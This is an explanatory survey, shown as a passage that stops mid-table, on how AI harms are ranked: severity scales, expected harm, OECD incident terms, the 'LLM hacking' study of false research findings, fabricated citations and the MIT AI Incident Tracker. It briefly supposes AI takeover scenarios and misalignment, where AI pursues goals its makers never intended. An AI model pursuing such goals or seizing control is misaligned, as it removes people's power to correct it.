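# Ranking AI harms from statistical error to catastrophe: the severity scales in use and how to explain them to the public

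## What it means to rank an AI harm

Ranking AI harms means ordering the bad outcomes of artificial intelligence, both actual and feared, from least to most serious. Legislators do this when they decide which events a company must report, governments when they plan for emergencies, and researchers when they look for patterns in records of past events. The task is hard because the outcomes have so little in common. Some cost money, others kill people or weaken elections, and the largest have never happened. Many of the scales in use have five levels, labeled from "negligible" or "minor" up to "catastrophic".

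Four imagined events span the range:

- A researcher has a language model (a system such as ChatGPT that reads and writes text) label thousands of documents. Some labels are wrong, and the published paper reports an effect that does not exist.
- Criminals clone an executive's voice with AI and talk an accounts clerk into sending them $2 million.
- An attacker uses an AI system to help plan an attack that kills 60 people.
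- AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back, a scenario known as an AI takeover.

The seemingly obvious order of these harms can change with the details. The false finding might concern a drug dose that thousands of doctors then prescribe, the police might catch the attacker a day early, or the takeover might have one chance in a million of happening. These details affect how many people are harmed, whether the harm occurs, and how likely it is, and "worse" can refer to any of these.

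### The dimensions of harm

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is the chance that it happens within a stated period. For example, in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government estimates the chance of attacks over two years and the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five, because malicious threats change faster.

How intense a harm is and how many people it affects are separate questions. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), judges score each imagined AI harm from 1 to 5 on severity (how intense it is), magnitude (how many people it could reach) and plausibility (how likely it is in the United States in 2029). The voice-cloning fraud is intense for one company but reaches almost nobody else, while a slightly wrong drug dose might do little to each patient but reach a great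 many. Anyone who combines severity and magnitude into a single number has to decide, even if only implicitly, how many mild injuries outweigh one ruined firm.

Harms also differ in whether they can be undone. A bank may recover the stolen money and a journal can retract the paper, but the deaths of the 60 people are permanent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests rules for deciding which AI events call for an international response, and it treats irreversibility as a separate criterion. It assesses irreversibility in four steps: whether anyone can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical systems, and return society to its earlier state. An AI takeover fails the second step because, by definition, people can't regain control.

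Strength of evidence is the dimension that people most easily confuse with likelihood. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), which describes how British officials compile the national risk register, each likelihood and impact score has a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the score and outside factors that could change it. The strength of evidence differs greatly between AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, mentions both deepfake fraud, which already harms people daily, and human extinction from AI this century, to which participants in a forecasting tournament gave a chance of roughly 3%. Investigators can count fraud victims, but the extinction figure rests on judgement about an event without precedent. Because the evidence is thin,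 the figure could be too high or too low, but this does not show that the harm is unlikely or would be mild.

These five dimensions matter most for comparing scales, but there are others. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew eleven dimensions from more than 30 existing frameworks and laws, including geographic scale, timeframe and whether the harm is tangible. They wrote for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many governments use as a starting point.

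### When severity and expected harm disagree

Risk managers usually want to combine severity and likelihood in one figure. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact. This is the expected harm, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

This can reverse a ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the attack that kills 60 people has a 1% chance of happening this year, its expected harm is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 deaths. If the false finding about a drug dose has a 50% chance of killing two patients, its expected harm is 0.5 × 2 = 1 death. The attack is thirty times worse by severity, but the false finding ranks first by expected harm. A hospital that must prepare for its worst day should look at the severity of the attack, while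 a ministry dividing a prevention budget has more reason to look at expected deaths.

If the takeover killed all 8 billion people, which not every version of the scenario involves, and had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening this year, its expected harm would be 80,000 deaths, far more than anything else on the list. If the chance were 1 in 10 billion, the expected harm would be 0.8 deaths, and the takeover would rank between the attack and the drug error. There is no record of past takeovers to help us choose between the two probabilities, so the choice depends on arguments about how a takeover might happen. Expected harm is a sound way to compare risks with known frequencies, but for the largest AI harms, people who disagree about one very uncertain probability will end up disagreeing about the whole ranking.

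### Ordinal scales and anchors

Most people who rate AI harms do not have numbers as good as these. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) points out that precise severity scores are often arbitrary. It cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, often give the same incident different ratings because information about it is incomplete. The paper instead proposes an ordinal scale, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since they show who came second but not by how many seconds.

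A harm at level 4 is worse than one at level 2, but the ranking doesn't show that it is twice as bad. The gap may be far larger. In the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, British guidance on tables that set severity against likelihood, neighbouring bands typically differ by a factor of ten when they have numerical values.

Multiplying a harm's severity level by its likelihood level is therefore an unreliable way to rank it. Suppose severity level 1 means one death, likelihood level 1 means a 1 in 10,000 chance, and each further level of either means ten times more. A harm at severity 5 and likelihood 1 has an expected toll of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 death. A harm at severity 2 and likelihood 4 has the same expected toll, 10 × 0.1 = 1 death, yet multiplying the levels gives 5 for the first and 8 for the second. Adding the levels correctly gives both harms the same score, 6, but only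 because every step is exactly tenfold. On a true ordinal scale, the size of the steps is unknown, so no arithmetic on the levels is reliable.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that little research had rigorously checked whether such tables improve decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing them with fully quantitative estimates that use ranges of values and probability distributions. That seems achievable for fraud, where losses can be traced through bank records, but the distributions for an AI takeover would be based on very little evidence.

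An ordinal scale becomes usable when each level has an anchor, a concrete description of what belongs there. Without anchors, each rater decides what "severe" means. Even with them, the same word can mean very different things on different scales, and the same event can get very different ratings. In the UK register, "moderate" covers up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, so an attack that kills 60 people would rate no higher than the middle of five levels on deaths alone. On the scale used by the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed, it would be "substantial", two levels below the top. It would also meet the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models.

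Anchors also have to match across kinds of harm, which is difficult. On the experts' scale, the top level begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss. Taken literally, this equates one death with a $100,000 loss. The same level includes "authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues concede might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They used the scale anyway because it was the best they could find for comparing such different harms.

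### Harm that happened and harm that might have

If the police catch the attacker a day early, nobody dies and the actual harm is close to zero, but the potential harm is as severe as before. Gomez and colleagues scored both for a real security hole that exposed the database of a platform for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). On a five-level scale, they rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm at 4 to 5. Because the first score is for recording past damage and the second is for planning how to prevent the next case, comparisons are misleading when one list mixes them. The UK register contains only scores for potential harm. For each risk, officials rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding the very unlikely extremes.

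Perset and Aranda distinguish incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which involve potential harm. Both categories include more serious grades.

| OECD term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Near misses belong here. |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster. |
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. |
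| Serious AI incident | The harm includes a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. |
| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. |

The fraud is an incident, since the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property. The attack is a serious incident, but so is an accident that kills one person, because the terms do not separate one death from 60 unless the event overwhelms a community. A takeover is a serious hazard while it is only possible. If it happened, it would be a disaster, a term that can also apply to an event in a single town. The false finding is harder to classify because a wrong result in a journal fits none of the listed harms until someone acts on it, so at first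 it is at most a hazard.

In 2025 the OECD made the terms part of a reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists five choices under "severity": hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Anyone who reads that list as a ranking will place a near miss that could have killed thousands below an incident that bruised one person. The form records the numbers of deaths, injuries and people affected in a separate, optional field.

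Diffuse harm builds up from many small events, so someone who rates each event separately will miss its full severity. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" in their definitions so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, a chatbot that at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. They estimate that a single image might score 2 to 3 and the whole pattern 4 to 5. The UK government leaves slow harms out of its main table. It classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change, and assesses it by a separate method.

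### Catastrophic and existential harm

"Catastrophic" is the usual name for the top level of a scale, but it has no common threshold. In the 2023 edition of the UK register, it referred to more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at 1 million deaths. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, use the word for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population, now some 800 million people. They must be counting people affected, not only deaths, since one of their examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of humanity at the time. Readers need to know which threshold applies to interpret a stated chance of "AI catastrophe".

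An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It differs from other catastrophes because humanity cannot recover from it, and it does not have to kill more people. A pandemic that killed 2 billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild, while a takeover that killed nobody would be existential if it left people permanently without power over their own future. Grey and Segerie also count a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. Some researchers want to put prevention first even where the probability is low, because humanity could not learn from such a mistake and try again. Others object to how much attention this takes from harms people suffer now.

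Scales with no upper limit on their top level hide the distinction between a large disaster and human extinction. If level 5 begins at 1 million deaths, a disaster that kills 2 million people and the extinction of humanity get the same score.

### Misuse, and harm without misuse

People use "misuse" in two senses. Perset and Aranda include both "intentional or unintentional misuse" in their definition of an incident, so the word covers the researcher who never checked the labels as well as the criminals with the cloned voice. Grey and Segerie use it only for people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. On the OECD's reporting form, "overreliance and intentional misuse" is a single answer to the question of how the AI system relates to the incident, so the answer doesn't separate the careless researcher from the criminals. The distinction matters for prevention because training and better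 checks may help the researcher but will not stop the criminals.

Many harms involve no misuse in either sense. An AI system can malfunction even when its user is careful. It can also pursue goals that its makers never intended, which Grey and Segerie call misalignment and which is where takeover scenarios usually start. They use the term systemic risks for harms that no single actor intends, such as mass unemployment from automation. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that rates reported harms for severity. The tracker classifies 567 of them (38%) under malicious actors and 314 under failures and limitations of AI systems. The rest fall under headings such as discrimination, misinformation and privacy, which do not show whether a user was careless or the system failed on its own.

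## False findings and invented references in AI-assisted research

There are many real cases like that of the researcher whose mislabeled documents produced an effect that does not exist. Scientists now use language models to label large collections of text and to find earlier papers to cite, work that assistants and librarians used to do. Researchers have measured how often each task goes wrong, so there is decent evidence on how likely these errors are. Their severity is harder to judge because it depends on what happens to an error after publication.

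### How an accurate labeler produces a false finding

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether supporters of party A write more hostile posts than supporters of party B. She collects 2,000 posts from each group and asks a language model to flag the hostile ones. In fact, 30% of the posts in each group are hostile. The model flags 90% of the hostile posts in both groups. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts in group A and 10% of those in group B, perhaps because group B uses more sarcasm.

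| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 600 | 600 |
| Hostile posts that the model flags | 540 | 540 |
| Harmless posts | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Harmless posts that the model flags | 70 | 140 |
| All flagged posts | 610 (30.5%) | 680 (34%) |

The measured gap is 3.5 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.02 on the standard test for comparing two proportions. If the groups were the same and the labels were right, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about twice in 100 tries. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, so she can publish the gap as a finding. The model labeled 93.5% of group A and 90% of group B correctly, which sounds accurate enough for most purposes.

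Collecting more posts makes the problem worse. With 20,000 in each group and the same error rates, the gap stays at 3.5 points while the p-value drops almost to zero. A quick check by hand would probably miss the problem. If she reread 100 harmless posts from each group, she would expect about 5 mistakes in one and 10 in the other, a gap that chance alone would produce nearly one time in five. To have a good chance of noticing the problem, she would need to reread more than 400 harmless posts from each group.

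Errors that fall equally on both groups can instead hide a real difference. Suppose the model flags 10% of harmless posts in both groups, and the true shares of hostile posts are 30% and 33%. Correct labels would give a significant result (p about 0.04). The model's labels give 34% and 36.4%, which raises the p-value to 0.11, and the researcher reports that she found no difference.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the general condition behind both examples. Estimates are unbiased only if the labeling errors average out to zero for every combination of the variables under study. A high accuracy score does not guarantee this, because it depends on how many labels are wrong, regardless of which ones. Even the leading models disagree on many labels, so they make different errors, and switching models may change a researcher's result.

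### The LLM hacking study

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels assigned by language models lead to wrong conclusions. "Hacking" here comes from "p-hacking", the practice of trying one analysis after another until the p-value falls below 0.05.

They took 37 labeling tasks from 21 published social science studies, all with human labels to compare against. In one task, the labeler decides whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, from a tiny version of Meta's Llama up to OpenAI's GPT-4o, labeled the texts using at least five sets of written instructions, or prompts, per task. This produced 13 million labels.

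The team then generated 2,361 hypotheses by splitting each dataset in two. About half of the splits used information that came with the data, such as the author's party or sex, and the rest used keywords. A typical hypothesis is that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The team tested each hypothesis with the human labels and with each set of model labels, and counted a wrong conclusion whenever the model labels led to a different answer from the human labels.

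The table below shows the results for the best model, the worst model and labels assigned at random. The false positives are a share of the hypotheses without a real difference, and the next two rows are shares of the hypotheses with a real difference.

| Error | What goes wrong | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (Type I) | The model's labels show a difference and the human labels do not | 26% | 26% | 8% |
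| Miss (Type II) | The human labels show a difference and the model's labels do not | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Wrong direction (Type S) | Both show a difference, but in opposite directions | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | The average of the error rate without a real difference and the error rate with one | 31% | 50% | 53% |

In a fourth type of error, Type M, the effect is real and the estimate has the right direction but the wrong size. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of its estimates for correctly detected effects were within 10% of the true size.

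The widely quoted figure of 31% is the overall risk for the best models. Someone who never looked at the texts and always reported "no difference" would score exactly 50%, because they would have no false positives but would miss every real difference. The smallest models did about as well as that.

The false positives are more worrying than the average suggests. Bigger models missed far fewer real effects but were barely better at avoiding false ones. Their false positive rate was between 26% and 33% for all 18 models, and it was the same for the best and worst models overall. The share of "significant" results that would be wrong depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. With GPT-4o's average error rates, about a third would be wrong if half of the hypotheses were true, and almost four in five if only one in ten were.

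The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from 5% for spotting humor to more than 65% for classifying political ideology with some models. High accuracy did not guarantee a low risk. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found a 50% risk despite a score of 93% on a common accuracy measure. The risk was also no lower on tasks where human labelers agreed with one another. The best warning sign available to researchers is a p-value close to 0.05, where error rates peaked, though clearly significant results were often wrong too.

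The 31% figure is not the share of published papers with AI labels that are wrong, because the hypotheses came from an automatic procedure and may be harder or easier than the ones researchers choose to test. The study also treats the human labels as correct, so any mistakes in them count against the models. But the team removed texts on which the human labelers disagreed, which probably left the models with easier material than they would meet in practice.

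### Accident and deliberate choice

The 31% is the risk of accidental error for an honest researcher who picks one reasonable model and one reasonable prompt. A dishonest researcher can try many combinations and publish the one that gives the answer he wants. At least one combination in the study produced a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Such a researcher could also hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3% of them. Even with only the seven best models, a choice reviewers would find hard to object to, he could create a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

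Ordinary p-hacking works on data that already exist, for instance by dropping inconvenient cases. In LLM hacking, the manipulation happens earlier, when the model creates the data, so the later analysis can be flawless. With or without manipulation, the published paper reports one model, one prompt and a significant result. There is also a large gray area, because a researcher who tries three prompts and keeps the one whose output "looks most sensible" may not realize that she is selecting for the result she expects.

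Intent makes no difference to the severity of a false finding, but it does raise the likelihood, since a determined cheat nearly always succeeds.

The field was not well prepared for accidental errors or cheating. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labeling with language models. They found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those did not address validating the model's labels.

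### What reduces the risk

The most effective remedy in the study was to use fewer labels, all made by people. With only 100 human labels and none from a model, the false positive rate was around 10%. Mixing human and model labels without correction produced rates of 30% to 38%. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model.

With only 50 hand-labeled posts from each party's supporters, the political scientist could not detect a real gap of three points, because the margin of error would be several times larger. Statistical corrections are meant to combine the accuracy of hand labels with the larger sample a model can label. A person labels a random sample, and the researcher uses it to estimate how much the model overcounts in each group, then subtracts that amount from the model's figure. In the first example, the model overcounts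 by 0.5 points in group A and by 4 points in group B. Subtracting these errors brings both groups back to 30% and removes the false finding.

But the researcher has to estimate the overcount from a small sample, and the uncertainty in that estimate carries over into the final result. Baumann and colleagues tested two corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. Both cut false positives sharply, and the second brought them down to the nominal 5% with only 100 human labels. However, the rate of missed effects rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix. That may be acceptable to someone announcing a new discovery but not to someone checking whether a drug has a rare side effect.

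Better prompts did little to reduce errors. Prompt choices, such as whether to include worked examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that the team's statistical model explained, and the model explained only 15% of the total variation. The paper recommends two safeguards against deliberate hacking. The first is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a model and a prompt before they see any results, and the second is reporting the outcome for every combination they tried.

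### Newer models

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Nobody seems to have rerun the study with 2026 models, so the current error rates are unknown and may well be lower. But several tests from autumn 2026 show that the mechanism behind the errors still exists.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three recent models short texts about people who shared a name with a celebrity. When a text contradicted what the models had learned about the celebrity, all three followed the text every time. When the text gave no information, the correct label was "cannot determine", but one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, often answered from memory instead. It assigned the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the same text used a made-up name. Almost all of these labels (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so someone who checked them against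 an encyclopedia would rarely find an error.

As in the worked example, the errors are concentrated in one group. Prompts that offered a bonus for specific answers made the problem worse by 12.4 points. Adding a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a name with someone famous eliminated the problem, and so did hiding the names, but both changes affected how well the models labeled gender.

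High accuracy still doesn't guarantee valid conclusions. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) compares ways of labeling video clips. On one dataset, the most accurate setup got the direction of an effect wrong, and the wrong result was statistically significant. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) looks at how hostility spreads in online conversations. Labels from language models made it appear that addressing someone as "you" leads to escalation, but the pattern came from the labeling. The bias appeared on every forum tested but not in conversations with chatbots. The paper recommends checking the model's labels separately in each category being compared, which would also have caught the political scientist's error.

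### Invented references

Errors in the second job, finding papers to cite, are easier to see. A language model with no source at hand can write a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist, giving a plausible title, a real journal and the names of people who work in the field. Researchers call such references hallucinated or fabricated.

In the largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, preprint servers where scientists post papers before peer review. The researchers searched for each reference's title in two large databases of scientific papers. For titles they could not find, they used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works and to repair garbled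 titles, then tried Google Scholar.

Some real references always fail such a search, because of typing errors or obscure journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use and attributed the increase since then to AI, without judging which individual references were invented. In August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, or about 12,700 invented references that month. If the trend continued to December, the total for 2025 would be 146,932.

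They call this figure conservative because they counted only references whose title does not exist and covered only part of the scientific literature. But the figure could also be too high. For example, databases take time to list new papers, so recent articles may cite real work that is not yet in them. The final search on Google Scholar should catch much of that. The rate was also higher in fields with more AI-assisted writing and in papers whose wording suggested it, which points to AI.

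Most of the increase in invented references came from papers in which fewer than one reference in ten was unmatched. Papers whose references were mostly fake remained rare, but some do get published. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, reported that a librarian looked up the 14 references in a Springer Nature journal article and found that 12 did not exist. The author said the references had been submitted in error.

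In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a second audit, a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues entitled *Fabricated citations*. It covers almost 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). ThePrint reported that the team found a total of 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

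Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references, but their rates differ widely. The *Lancet* total works out at one fabricated reference in 24,000. Both audits drew biomedical papers from PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 is about one in 370, some 65 times higher. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the *Lancet* figure is an average over three years that began when fabrication was rare.

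The selection of references probably explains more. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed gives to each paper it lists, and left out the other 23%. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so many fakes were presumably among the references left out. According to Practical Neurology, the team also estimated how many of its flagged references were truly fabricated but not how many fabrications it had missed. For both reasons, the *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum.

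Audits of this kind can also overcount fake references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. Its authors later corrected this finding. The software had read the references from PDF files, where a lost space can break a valid identifier and a piece of a table can look like a reference to a missing work. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a test of five models on orthodontic questions, counting failed database look-ups as proof that a reference did not exist raised the measured rate of fabrication from 74.2% to 89.8%.

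### Is the problem fading?

On November 28, 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly collection of links, ran the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". A headline is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible because a model that can search the web or a database can copy a reference from a real record instead of making one up.

Models without web search are still unreliable. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) tested models with web search switched off and found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%, a range too wide for an average to mean much. Progress has also been uneven. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks. Early versions of GPT-4o did much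 better than GPT-3.5, but results had worsened again by GPT-5.1, which invented 6.57% of its citations. GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, so this shows only that a newer model can be worse than an older one.

Even if the newest models have stopped inventing references, the scientific record will take longer to recover, because papers appear months after they are written and not everyone uses the best model. Topaz also told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged for invented references were still uncorrected.

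Google Scholar can make an invented reference look real. It creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if it has never found a copy. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication but appear in the reference lists of other papers. A student who looks up such a title will find it and may conclude that the paper exists.

Citing a real paper for something it does not say is a less visible error than inventing a reference, and could persist longer. Search tools do not prevent it, and an author who has checked that the paper exists may feel safe. Hosseini, an outside expert whom Retraction Watch interviewed about the *Lancet* letter, called inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations the "bigger and more important problem" and said that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

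### From a paper to a patient

A wrong label or a fake reference can hurt a patient only after passing through several stages, usually from the paper to a review of many papers, then to a clinical guideline, and finally to a doctor who follows it. The evidence gets weaker with each step.

1. **An AI error enters a published paper.** For invented references this is certain, and the audits count them. For false findings the evidence comes from experiments like the one by Baumann and colleagues, which show that the error is easy to make but not how many published results it has spoiled.
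2. **The error reaches a review.** Invented references often turn up in review articles that shape clinical guidelines, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes how one unreliable paper can be summarized again and again until its claim looks like the consensus of a field. That is a description of how it could happen, without a case in which AI was the origin.
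3. **The review changes a guideline.** Guidelines depend on the studies behind them, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* explains how fabricated or later retracted studies can enter a meta-analysis (a review that pools the numbers from several studies) and distort the recommendations. This concerns unreliable research in general, most of it older than today's AI.
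4. **A patient receives worse treatment.** The same article says that misleading recommendations can directly shape patient care. Nobody seems to have traced an injured patient back to an AI error in a research paper.

A false finding is probably more dangerous than an invented reference, because it comes with numbers that a meta-analysis can use. A nonexistent paper has no data, so it cannot change the result of a meta-analysis. It can only make a claim look better supported than it is, and the claim may still be true. False findings nevertheless get less attention, because nobody can expose them by looking up a title.

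The harm from false findings depends heavily on how often they influence reviews and guidelines, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 papers contain a false finding about a treatment. If 5% of them influence a review and one in ten of those reviews changes a guideline, there will be five bad guidelines. If each applies to 100,000 patients and raises their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, it causes 10 deaths, for a total of 50. If only 0.5% of the papers influence a review, the total is 5 deaths. There are no good estimates of these rates for AI errors, so the expected harm could easily be ten times higher or lower than any proposed figure.

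In the worse version of this example, the errors kill almost as many people as the attack in the opening list. But no doctor would notice 10 additional deaths among 100,000 patients, so there would be no incident to report or rate. Some accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe also start with small failures that slowly accumulate, though the step from faulty papers to catastrophe is much more speculative than the steps above.

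### Errors that are older than AI

A skeptic could reply that science was full of errors long before language models and has learned to live with them. This objection has considerable merit. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay investigated a nonexistent paper that looked like a typical AI invention and found it cited in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to the article on research integrity, retractions grew by about 22% a year between 2000 and 2022, while publications grew by about 6%. Language models can hardly have caused that difference. Human labelers are also biased, and a small change in their instructions can shift the results.

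The study by Baumann and colleagues cannot show whether AI has made research less reliable, because it treats human labels as the truth. It measures how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. To find out whether reliability has fallen, someone would have to compare both sets of labels with a better standard, such as labels from a large panel of experts. The audit by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to answering the question for references, since it subtracts the errors that already occurred before AI was in use.

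Journals and preprint servers catch some invented references. In August 2025, the manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times as many invented references as those they accepted, even though the moderators do not systematically check reference lists. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review. If a paper had to pass both checks at these rates, about two thirds of its invented references would survive.

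References could be checked much better than they are now. A computer can look up every title when an author submits a manuscript, and the *Lancet* letter recommends that journals build this into their submission systems. False findings from faulty labels can't be caught this way, because a reviewer needs a fresh set of human labels to find them, and producing those takes time and money.

Language models also reduce the effort needed to produce false findings, which is the best argument that the problem has changed. Manipulating human labels required recruiting and training a new team for every attempt, which Baumann and colleagues think made large-scale cheating impractical. With a language model, another attempt takes a new sentence in the prompt and a few minutes. Honest mistakes also take less effort to make. On arXiv, researchers whose papers contained invented references had published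 62% less than comparable colleagues before 2023, but had largely caught up by 2025.

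## The MIT AI Incident Tracker: scoring harms that have happened

A false finding that slightly worsens the treatment of 100,000 patients is unlikely to make the news. AI harms that do make the news often end up in the AI Incident Database, which is maintained by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in that database on five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

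### From a news story to a score

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original process, which has four steps:

1. Someone submits a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. The editors review it and also search for further cases themselves. Reports about the same event share one incident number.
2. A language model reads all the reports on an incident, summarizes them and lists the harms by category. It also classifies the cause and the type of risk.
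3. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of the harm in each category. This time it sees only the list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings.
4. The model writes a short justification for every decision, so anyone who doubts a rating can look up the reasoning. It also notes how far the reports contain enough information for a reliable rating.

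Because steps 2 and 3 are separate, a harm that the model leaves out of the summary can't be rated properly later.

Each category gets three ratings, one each for direct harm, indirect harm (secondary effects), and harm that the model infers from the description. The scale originally had ten categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes the current version, which has thirteen. The three new categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

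### Where the categories and levels come from

The original categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity, such as a person, company or place; harm or potential harm to that entity; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 meets this definition, because the car's software struggled to recognize jaywalkers as pedestrians. A 2017 crash in Delhi does not, because the driverless metro train hit a wall after staff failed to deploy its brakes following a maintenance check.

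The framework separates tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible ones, such as discrimination and privacy violations. CSET's annotators identified deaths very consistently but often disagreed about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish soccer club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might see emotional distress and therefore harm.

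Hoffmann and Frase left severity for future work, so the tracker's five levels do not come from their framework. An older CSET scale, documented on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, gave each incident one overall rating and treated near misses like actual harm, so a car that almost killed a pedestrian was as "severe" as one that did. Of about 100 incidents, annotators rated 46 negligible and 6 severe. For the tracker, Mylius chose to rate each category separately and to tie the levels to figures where possible.

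Saeri and colleagues later adapted Mylius's scale so that experts could forecast future harms with it. The table gives their anchors for four categories.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to slight irregularities | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
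| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
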